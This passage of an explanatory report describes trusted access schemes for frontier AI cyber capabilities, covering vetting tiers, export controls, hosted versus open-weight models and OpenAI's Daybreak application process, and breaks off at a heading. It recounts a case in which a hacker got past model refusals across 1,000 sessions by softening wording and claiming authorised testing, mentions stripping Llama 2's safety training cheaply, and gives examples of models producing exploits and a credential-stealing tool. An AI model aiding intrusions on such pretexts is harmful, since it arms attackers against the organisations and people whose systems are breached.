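# Trusted access schemes for advanced AI systems across jurisdictions

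## What is a trusted access scheme?

A trusted access scheme lets vetted people, organisations or countries use AI capabilities that the general public cannot get. The access comes with set conditions and can be revoked. AI companies began running such schemes for cybersecurity in 2026. The schemes cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, some of which can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The US government has since helped choose who gets access, and G7 leaders have discussed an arrangement for allies.

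A security researcher's request shows how a trusted access scheme works. In December 2025 the makers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw in one of its components. Anyone who runs an affected site has good reason to want an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to check that the repair works. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes what happened when a user asked GPT-5.5, then the company's newest model, for one. An ordinary account got a warning or a refusal, with an offer of safer help such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. An account OpenAI had vetted got the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on and a file of instructions.

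The next request was to run the exploit against a live website. Vetted access to GPT-5.5 did not cover this, and the model offered to plan a check of the user's own systems instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of users under stronger checks, wrote the attack routine and tested it successfully on the practice server. These are OpenAI's own demonstrations, and the company has since changed its line-up of models. But OpenAI trained the Cyber variant mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the answers differed because the users had different levels of approved access.

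Finding software flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both protection and attack. OpenAI launched its vetting programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user might want to patch the code or to break into a system that runs it. A provider that judges the request by its wording alone must either turn away honest defenders or serve some attackers. In April, OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user as well as on the model.

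Vetting has limits, because a vetted user can later become dishonest or have their account stolen. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) treats restricting access to vetted users and uses as one of several safeguards, alongside training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and protecting it from theft.

### The five choices

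Anyone who sets up a trusted access scheme has to settle who decides on access, who qualifies as trusted, what they can access, on what conditions, and how they can lose that access.

In the React example, the provider (the company that runs the model and serves it to users) was OpenAI, and it decided who got access. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, works with the US government to review every applicant for the highest of its vetting programme's three tiers, according to its guide to the *Cyber Verification Program*. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework in which developers and federal agencies select "trusted partners" together. An earlier Stanford University survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), recommended that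 a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users, partly so that auditors need not fear losing their access after reporting something unflattering.

The trusted party can be a person, an organisation or a country. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, accepts individuals into its lower tier but takes applications for the upper tier only from businesses. Anthropic makes a similar distinction and also limits approved users in its two upper tiers to 75 and 25 per organisation. When a provider trusts an organisation, it relies on that organisation to choose and supervise staff whom the provider may never check itself. Trusting a whole country, an idea that came up in the G7 talks, would extend that reliance much further.

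A trusted access scheme often just lowers the rate of refusal on a model that everyone can use. It can also offer a separate model, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, or early access to a new one. In April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let them find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became generally available or reached malicious actors. In August the company added a less direct form of access, in which security products run the successor model in the background and give the customer only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot prompt the model, and so cannot steer it towards writing an attack. Even the most permissive tier excludes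 some uses. Anthropic, for example, prohibits mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks at every level.

The conditions usually begin with proof of identity. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks have long had to carry out, verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. OpenAI's checks on individuals include a government identity document and signals such as the state of the user's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Some providers also ask for an attestation, a signed statement by applicants about who they are, how they will use the model or how they protect their accounts. Organisations applying to Anthropic attest that they use multi-factor authentication. An attestation gives weaker assurance than a KYC check because the provider relies on the applicant's word instead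 of examining evidence, though it has grounds to expel the applicant if the statement proves false. Other conditions govern use. OpenAI forbids resale and allows work only on systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test. It also warns that buying its services does not guarantee admission.

Users can lose access in several ways. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An individual in OpenAI's programme who fails to set up the required hardware security key goes back to an ordinary account with standard access. Governments can also intervene, as on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British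 defence think tank RUSI, Anthropic suspended them for every customer because complying selectively was too difficult. Both models later returned.

The directive relied on export control law, which states use to restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the US rules, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed exports* states that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

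### Hosted access and downloadable models

All five choices require that the user never gets a copy of the model itself. The governance researcher Toby Shevlane explained why in *Structured Access* (2022), before the current schemes existed. Shevlane described a trained model as both information and a tool. The information is a file of numerical parameters (the "weights"). Anyone with the file can inspect, copy and change it, or run it as a tool on a suitable computer. A company that publishes the weights therefore gives away both. Under hosted access, the company keeps the model on its own computers and takes requests over the internet, so people can use the tool without getting the information. Shevlane compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

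The provider of a hosted model can require users to log in, sort them into tiers, cap their requests, monitor for forbidden uses and close accounts. It can also change the rules later, which matters when nobody could foresee a harm at release. Many of these controls are ordinary cloud administration. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes platforms that tie each request to a customer account and keep records of it. It reports that OpenAI retains abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google's cloud service has a 60-day retention tier for certain models in dual-use contexts. The survey distinguishes this account identity from full know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A provider may know which account sent a request and still know little about the person or company behind it.

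A provider that hosts a model can't always see how it is used. Some customers have agreements that the provider won't store their requests, and others use the model through another company's platform. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits in both situations, because it would know less about who was using them, in what setting and for what purpose.

The publisher loses these powers with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests, and can pass copies to people the publisher would have rejected. The publisher cannot recall those copies. Shevlane argued that releasing only part of the information does not solve the problem, because there is no point at which users know enough to do good with a model but too little to do harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this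 with DialoGPT, a chatbot they worried would produce offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, so it could not reply unless users found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

A developer can use technical measures to control a downloaded copy of a model, such as requiring a licence key, encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret code, or building the model so that any alteration ruins its performance. Shevlane thought these measures worth pursuing for uses such as self-driving cars, which cannot rely on an internet connection, but called the effort an uphill struggle.

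Hosting a model restricts access only while its weights remain private. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service ahead of a planned publication of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). People can also train a new model on a hosted model's answers, which is one reason to cap requests.

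*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) turns the argument into a proposal to offer the most capable systems only through hosted interfaces or formal access agreements, with identity checks, logs and the power to revoke access, so that some party is accountable for every use. This would concentrate power in the provider, which Shevlane called the obvious criticism of the idea. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, but one of them would have to take on that role, and hosting a model does not by itself make that happen.

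### Defenders, evaluators and governments

RUSI's commentary distinguishes three kinds of requests to AI companies for special access, which are often conflated in debate about "trusted access". Cybersecurity defenders want to use a model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Independent evaluators want to test whether the model is safe and secure. Governments want to see what a model can do, preferably before anyone else.

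The groups need different kinds of access. A hospital's security team needs a model that will answer its questions but has no use for the developer's internal records, which an evaluator may need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the practice as third-party evaluation of developers' systems and practices, and verification of their safety claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". How deep the access must go is unsettled. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but, as RUSI points out, does not define the term.

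A government preview is defined by its timing. Under Executive Order 14409, developers would voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This applies to "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified test. The EU's AI Office can also examine models, but its powers come from a published statute, a difference RUSI considers central. RUSI also objects that "trusted partner" and "preview access" are political labels used in place of technical descriptions. This is a fair criticism of the order's text, which lists confidentiality and security protections for the preview but does not specify whether officials would send ordinary prompts, use a version without safeguards or receive the weights.

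The company programmes of 2026 serve mainly the defenders. Evaluation and preview enter the politics of trusted access chiefly where governments bargain for them.

### From staged release to identity checks

Developers have held models back from the public since at least GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It therefore published four versions in order of size over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November, and studied the effects of each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes a parallel measure in which four research institutions received the model early under a non-commercial legal agreement, or could draw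 samples from the larger versions through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how readily people fall for machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might misuse the model. The universities of Oregon and Texas at Austin worked on bias and on detecting the model's output. All four institutions resembled today's evaluators more than today's defenders.

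OpenAI found little evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, students at Brown University built and published a similar model, and OpenAI accepted that keeping its model secret would not stop a motivated imitator. In November it released the full version for anyone to download.

Shevlane later declined to count GPT-2 as structured access, the 2022 chapter's term for controlled, arm's-length use of a model. Limiting model size was too crude a control because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just dangerous tasks, and users could modify the versions they downloaded. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through a hosted interface in 2020, did qualify. OpenAI considered some uses of GPT-3 generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts.

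RUSI regards the restrictions of 2026 more as a consolidation of the 2019 approach than a break with it. Developers do still withhold models, but the basis for withholding has changed. OpenAI's staged release in 2019 made successively larger versions of a model available over time, until everyone had access to the full model. The newer programmes grant access according to the user's identity, and their tiers have no built-in date for opening to the public. OpenAI started its programme as a pilot in February 2026. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as moving away from restricting what its models can do and towards verifying who may use the most sensitive capabilities, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In October, Anthropic replaced the single level of its own verification programme with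 three tiers.

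## Why give some users more capability than others?

Trusted access schemes put into practice a policy called differential access, which gives defenders stronger capabilities than other people get, or gives them the same capabilities earlier. The case for it rests on four claims:

- Some AI capabilities help attackers and defenders alike.
- A provider that refuses these capabilities to everyone deprives defenders of tools they need.
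- A provider that releases them to everyone strengthens attackers.
- Providers can tell honest applicants from malicious ones well enough to serve the first group and turn away the second.

If all four hold, a provider does better by treating users differently than by applying one rule to all. The argument also assumes that people the provider turns away cannot easily get an equivalent model elsewhere, which open-weight models have made doubtful.

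### Telling defence from attack

Attackers and defenders use many of the same skills, especially for finding and exploiting security flaws. Automated penetration testing, in which software attacks a network to find its weak points, produces a list that is equally useful to the network's owner and an intruder. A working exploit helps a security team decide which flaws to fix first, but a criminal can build the same exploit into malware. The overlap is smaller in detection, where a model that searches network records for signs of a break-in mostly helps the defender.

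A case made public in June 2026 shows how little the wording of a request reveals about the user's intent. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a report by OALABS Research on a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker got past the objection by wording the request less aggressively and stressing that the work was authorised. A genuine tester might have typed much the same things, and Uren concludes that only the user's intent separates the two.

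### What happens under a single rule

A framework for AI developers published in 2025, before the current schemes began, calls the result of refusing everyone an "offensive overhang". Attackers get strong AI elsewhere, such as from an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, a stolen model or one built by a state, while defenders go without. The framework also notes that defenders do not always need AI. Multi-factor authentication and careful software design protect systems whatever AI can do, so refusing everyone slows defenders but does not leave them without protection.

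The OALABS case is also relevant to the claim that general release strengthens attackers. The hacker took few precautions and often typed only vague instructions that showed little skill. The models researched the targets, wrote the exploit code and collected the data. Newer models can do more. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests on a "cyber range", a simulated network built for practice attacks. Two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off broke into the network in every run they completed, although its designers had not planted a route in.

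General release helps defenders too, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models who gains most from it. The model separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal, copy or buy a comparable system, from opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, and from defenders, many of whom have few alternatives. If a group acquires substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that a member still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's baseline uses assumed rather than measured values of λ, 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year of restriction, a sophisticated attacker would have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender would have a 50% chance. Under these assumptions, restriction holds back defenders more than sophisticated attackers.

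Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for a released capability, so they gain nearly all of it. The argument that release arms attackers is therefore most convincing when applied to this group. Whether release does more harm than good overall depends on how much damage these attackers do and how well defenders use the same tools. Commey compares hosted access, a head start for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each is best under some set of assumptions.

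### Three forms of differential access

The 2025 framework recommends three forms of access, depending on the level of danger. "Promote Access" suits modest capabilities, including those that open-weight models already offer. The developer makes the model widely available and encourages defenders to adopt it, for example with discounts, technical help or early access. "Manage Access" suits medium and higher risks. Everyone gets a basic service, and vetted defenders get more, with stricter identity checks and monitoring at each step. "Deny by Default" is for the most dangerous systems, such as one that would give a small criminal group the hacking abilities of a state. Only a few selected defenders can use these systems, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments can.

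To choose between them, a developer first measures what the model can do. The framework suggests AISI's scale, which runs from 0 for no cybersecurity skill to 6 for the skill of a well-resourced state. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The framework uses capability as a stand-in for risk because estimating real-world harm would require detailed modelling of how attackers and defenders would use the system.

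The developer then ranks defenders by how much others depend on them and how safely they could use the model. Makers of operating systems rank high on both. Many energy companies are critical but lack the staff to use advanced AI safely, so the framework proposes helping them through their security suppliers. Independent researchers are less critical individually, but they can find flaws in software that many others use. This ranking favours large organisations. The framework warns that tiers may widen the gap between well-funded defenders and poorly funded ones, and that the most important defenders are also attractive targets for people trying to steal access.

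It sketches four schemes:

- Suppliers of security products to the energy sector get early access, while governments provide test sites and help with adoption.
- Vetted security researchers can request exploits that the model refuses to other users.
- A small group of major technology and security companies uses new models to find flaws before releasing software.
- A developer or government keeps the model to itself, attacks a client's systems as a hostile state might, and reports the weaknesses.

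OpenAI's vetting programme resembles the scheme for researchers, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing resembles the one for major companies. No company programme described so far matches the fourth scheme, though Anthropic's background service, like that scheme, gives customers results without letting them use the model directly.

According to the framework, developers still lacked filters that could reliably recognise dual-use requests and withstand "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also needed ways to produce a narrow model for defensive work. They could train a smaller model to copy selected skills, or disrupt the parts of a model that support unwanted skills, but nobody had shown that either method would remove enough danger while leaving a useful tool. Existing tests mostly measured how well a model could attack, so developers had less evidence about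 how much it would help defenders.

Monitoring can also compromise privacy and security, because a defender's requests may expose customer data or weaknesses in its own network. The framework suggests research into homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, and secure enclaves, which process data in an isolated part of a computer chip. OpenAI has warned that its more permissive models may come with limits where it cannot see requests, which suggests that privacy and oversight still conflicted in 2026.

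### Tiers with a ceiling

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* builds its tiers around AI systems, whereas the 2025 framework starts with the defender. The lowest tier, "AI for Learning", consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" serves researchers and businesses and requires registration, identity checks and usage records, with stricter requirements for more capable models. The top tier would restrict frontier systems to vetted organisations using them for approved purposes.

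Four measures determine a system's tier: what it can do, how independently it acts, how serious an error would be in its field, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The highest result on any measure sets the tier, so a developer could not move a powerful model into the learning tier by calling it a tutor. Under the proposal, independent evaluation bodies would certify these decisions, and an international standards organisation would publish the criteria. The 2025 framework leaves most of these decisions to developers.

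MAIAM also sets a "Capability Boundary", the point beyond which humans could no longer keep effective control of a system. Under MAIAM, nobody should build or deploy a system above this boundary, whatever the access rules. Vetting users would not be enough, because such a system would be dangerous even when honest people used it. The boundary works only if someone can locate it, and MAIAM leaves that task to a separate framework, the SAFE AI Operating Point.

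The two proposals also differ on what to do when open-weight models catch up. Under the 2025 framework, a developer may prefer to widen access to a model once open ones match it, because restricting it then hinders defenders more than attackers. MAIAM would still withhold the weights of frontier-class systems from the public. It cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight Meta model, for less than $200 of computing. It concedes that some developers will publish weights anyway, so its rules would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive but would not end it.

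### How certain must the provider be?

No vetting process is perfect, so a provider needs to know how much doubt about an applicant it can accept. Let p be the chance that the applicant is malicious, B the benefit of serving an honest applicant, and H the added harm of serving a malicious one. Admission brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected harm of pH. The benefit is larger when

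p < B / (B + H).

Suppose that B is 1 and H is 999. The limit is then 1 in 1,000. If a provider admitted 1,000 applicants and exactly one was malicious, the 999 units of benefit from the others would only offset the harm from the malicious one. This calculation doesn't show whether identity checks can establish so low a risk, especially across borders.

The formula explains why schemes have tiers. Explaining a known flaw might have an H of 9, which would make a 10% risk acceptable, while help with attacking a live system might have an H of 999. Monitoring users and being able to close their accounts reduce H, because the provider may stop a malicious user early. Both quantities are hard to estimate. The benefit of serving an organisation depends partly on whether someone attacks it. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that lists of approved organisations "cannot anticipate who will be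 attacked next".

H includes only the harm beyond what the applicant could do with other models. If a criminal could do 90% of the damage with an open-weight model, refusing access prevents only the remaining 10%. Likewise, B includes only the benefit beyond what an honest applicant could get from an alternative. The table uses the same hypothetical numbers and assumes that a substitute provides 90% of the effect.

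| Who has a good substitute? | B | H | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 1 | 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Malicious applicants only | 1 | 99.9 | about 1 in 101 |
| Honest applicants only | 0.1 | 999 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Both | 0.1 | 99.9 | 1 in 1,000 |

Open-weight models therefore justify looser vetting only when attackers can use them more easily than defenders can, the imbalance Commey examines. If both sides benefit equally, the acceptable risk stays the same, but each access decision matters less and the scheme may no longer be worth running.

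It is hard to establish whether attackers or defenders benefit more from open models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that defenders can use these models to draft patches or examine private code that they cannot send to outside companies. They must still pay for computers, engineers and checks on the results. Attackers face some obstacles too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that websites hosting models can remove them, which puts off many casual users.

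### How far open-weight models trail

Uren takes the objection furthest, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". In Uren's view, governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and should focus on securing systems.

Five months after the US directive against foreign access to Mythos 5, people abroad could download a model with comparable results on some cyber tests. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful attack cost about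 $42.

The best closed models had improved further by then. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, which AISI called its hardest range to date, but neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed it. In December, AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" since July, even though the abilities available to everyone had grown.

The July estimate comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matched each open model with an earlier closed model of similar performance and counted the months between their releases. The gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, trailed by four months on 70 short tasks. On a longer simulated attack, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the evidence from long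 attacks weaker because it had fewer of them to compare.

Other researchers have reached similar figures. In October, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published this figure, found in May that the average lag in general capability since January was shorter, at four months.

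A gap of a few months between models can hide a large difference in what they can do. In July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, worked with AISI to compare Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, with closed models. CAISI (2026) reports a test on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's engine for running web code. The most serious outcome was an exploit that let the model run code of its choice. The best closed models achieved this in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best closed models. That network had no active defenders, so success there does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

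These results weaken the case for withholding help with routine hacking. Uren argues that attackers no longer need a frontier model for such work. The case for withholding help is stronger for the hardest tasks, where closed models still offer capabilities that downloadable models lack.

### Whether months are enough to patch

Supporters of restriction can accept that open models will catch up and still value the delay. AISI describes the delay as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Project Glasswing had the same purpose.

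For the head start to work, defenders must deploy their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. In Commey's model, defenders finish at a random time with rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute with rate λ, and public release comes after a fixed period τ. The chance that defenders finish first is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose attackers need five months on average to find a substitute, and general release comes after six. These numbers are hypothetical, though five months is close to the gap AISI has measured. With the same lead, defenders who need one month on average are about twice as likely to finish in time (83%) as defenders who need six (40%).

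Patching is often slow. The 2025 framework estimates that fixing a flaw and installing the update takes weeks or months even when developers and users act fast, and some flaws go unnoticed for years. Fixes can also help attackers. For *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Even if a frontier model finds a flaw first, an attacker with a weaker model may be able to exploit it after the fix is public but before users receive the update.

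Faster discovery also creates more repair work. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026, which some called "Black October". Emergency responders were under strain, but Lambert saw this partly as a sign that the system was working, with more people and resources going into repairs. Lambert expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

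Shah and colleagues proposed using AI to speed up patching in critical infrastructure, so that attackers who gained access to a dangerous model could do less damage with it. Providers therefore have a reason to grant access to the people who maintain and update software, as well as those who search it for flaws. If defenders find flaws much faster than they fix them, a head start of several months over attackers may end with the most important systems still exposed.

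## How do AI companies decide which users and organisations to trust?

A provider cannot see whether an applicant is malicious, so it relies on evidence about who the applicant is, what work they do, what they promise and how they behave once they have access. OpenAI has published its procedures for individuals and organisations, along with the contract that organisations accept.

### How OpenAI's programme grew

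OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 with two routes. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals. Researchers and teams who wanted a more permissive model could register interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in API credits, which pay for requests that a customer's software sends directly to a model. The credits were for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first recipients as Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which research vulnerabilities.

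On 14 April OpenAI added more tiers to its trusted access programme. Customers in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. The expansion came a week after Anthropic introduced its Mythos model through Project Glasswing (SecureWorld, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program*, 2026). OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria, strong identity checks and more automation over time. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, found the announcement hard to follow.

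OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present two tiers on 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer cyber restrictions. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, such as finding unknown flaws and developing exploits. OpenAI released the newest of these, described in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November. Red approval does not include this model, so a business needs further approval to use it.

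### An individual's application

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI said in August that both tiers were open to them and some may hold Red access as an exception. An individual applicant must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI sets out the steps:

1. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security and registers at least two secure ways to sign in. One must work across devices, and one must be a physical security key.
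2. OpenAI signs the applicant out everywhere and disables passwords and codes sent by email or text message. The applicant saves recovery keys and signs in again.
3. The applicant verifies their identity. Persona, an outside verification company, processes a photo of a government identity document.
4. The applicant chooses which physical key to use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI reviews the application and shows the result. Completing the earlier steps does not guarantee approval.

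Biometric Update explains that the identity check ties a real person to an account, and the physical key protects that account at each later login. Without the key, someone who stole a password would gain the owner's trusted access. OpenAI accepts only keys that keep the login credential on the device, where nobody can copy it. The key must also supply signed information about its model during registration, so that OpenAI can confirm it is a suitable type.

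OpenAI phased in these requirements. In May, it told individuals using its most permissive models to turn on Advanced Account Security from 1 June. In August, it extended the rule to every individual member and added the physical key, with a deadline of 1 September. The same date appeared in OpenAI's help pages that month, but the deadline for existing members in the current help pages is 1 October.

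When OpenAI reviews an application, it considers the identity evidence, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last factor concerns the benefit of admitting someone (B in the previous section's admission formula), and it favours a person who maintains widely used software over one who protects a single small business. Assessing it also requires judgement, which is in tension with the promise of objective criteria. OpenAI's overview of the programme does not explain how the company weighs the factors.

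An applicant who fails the identity check can try again if the system allows it. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The guide also says that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, but does not list them.

Approved members can lose access without misusing the model. Someone who turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying key may lose approval, and correcting the setting does not restore it. They must verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed. OpenAI also removed access from a group of Blue members after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told them to reapply. It did not describe the fault, so it is unclear whether the process had approved people it should have rejected.

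Some safeguards still apply to approved members. Automated classifiers check for suspicious cyber activity and can block a request, slow it down or send it to another model. The model itself may also refuse. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, members must turn on the reduced safeguards before making a request.

### What the two tiers unlock

Many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A separate filter can block a request to OpenAI's models, or the model itself can refuse because of its training. Blue removed the filter from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's main model for cyber defence, but left the model's training unchanged.

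For the most sensitive requests, removing the filter made almost no difference. OpenAI built an internal test from requests to chain exploits together, bypass logins, gain higher privileges on a computer and carry out other advanced tasks. It measured how often each model complied:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
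| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI designed the test around requests that ordinary models refuse, so the result is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with routine work such as reviewing code or analysing malware. It does show that OpenAI's main barrier is between individuals, who get little additional help with these advanced tasks even after passing every check, and businesses with Red access, which get nearly all of it.

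One of OpenAI's examples shows how much Red relies on the user's honesty. The request was for a Mac program that would bypass the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypt Chrome's cookies, the small files that can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, and the other three configurations refused. A security tester might need such a tool to show a client what an intruder could steal, but a thief could use it unchanged. OpenAI forbids credential theft at every tier, so here it relies on the user having permission.

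Red does not always give users a more capable model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6 Sol also performed best on a harder exploit test with a standard limit on the number of steps.

By the end of November, OpenAI offered Blue members reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but required Red access for reduced refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. On GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Blue members got reduced refusals inside an organisation that had Red approval, and standard safeguards elsewhere.

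### An organisation's application

For businesses, OpenAI mainly checks the company and lets it choose its own users. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the organisation first fills in a form about itself, a contact person, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned use. Persona then emails the contact to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the company equivalent of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI itself reviews the organisation's eligibility and suitability, and decides whether it qualifies for Blue, Red or both.

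OpenAI may also ask about the organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and the work it wants to support. In late November OpenAI moved applications into its products. Any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Governments have a separate form. Customers who reach the models through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service still need OpenAI's approval.

After approval, an administrator decides which employees or software projects can use the reduced safeguards. OpenAI advises administrators to leave access off for the workspace as a whole and turn it on for selected roles. It suggests testing the setup by asking the model for the React exploit described at the start of this report. If the model refuses, the organisation may still have approval, but the administrator may have chosen the wrong project or model.

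Organisations also follow different security rules. In May OpenAI allowed them to attest that their single sign-on system (one company login for many services) resists phishing, instead of having each employee enrol in Advanced Account Security. Red customers must now enforce single sign-on. By default, organisations that connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber must also send requests from approved internet addresses, which makes a stolen access key harder to use elsewhere. This control shows which network a request came from, but not which employee sent it or whether they were connecting to that network from another country.

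Daybreak does not automatically include Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not store a customer's requests. OpenAI generally requires customers with Zero Data Retention to have an additional arrangement, called Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

### What an organisation promises

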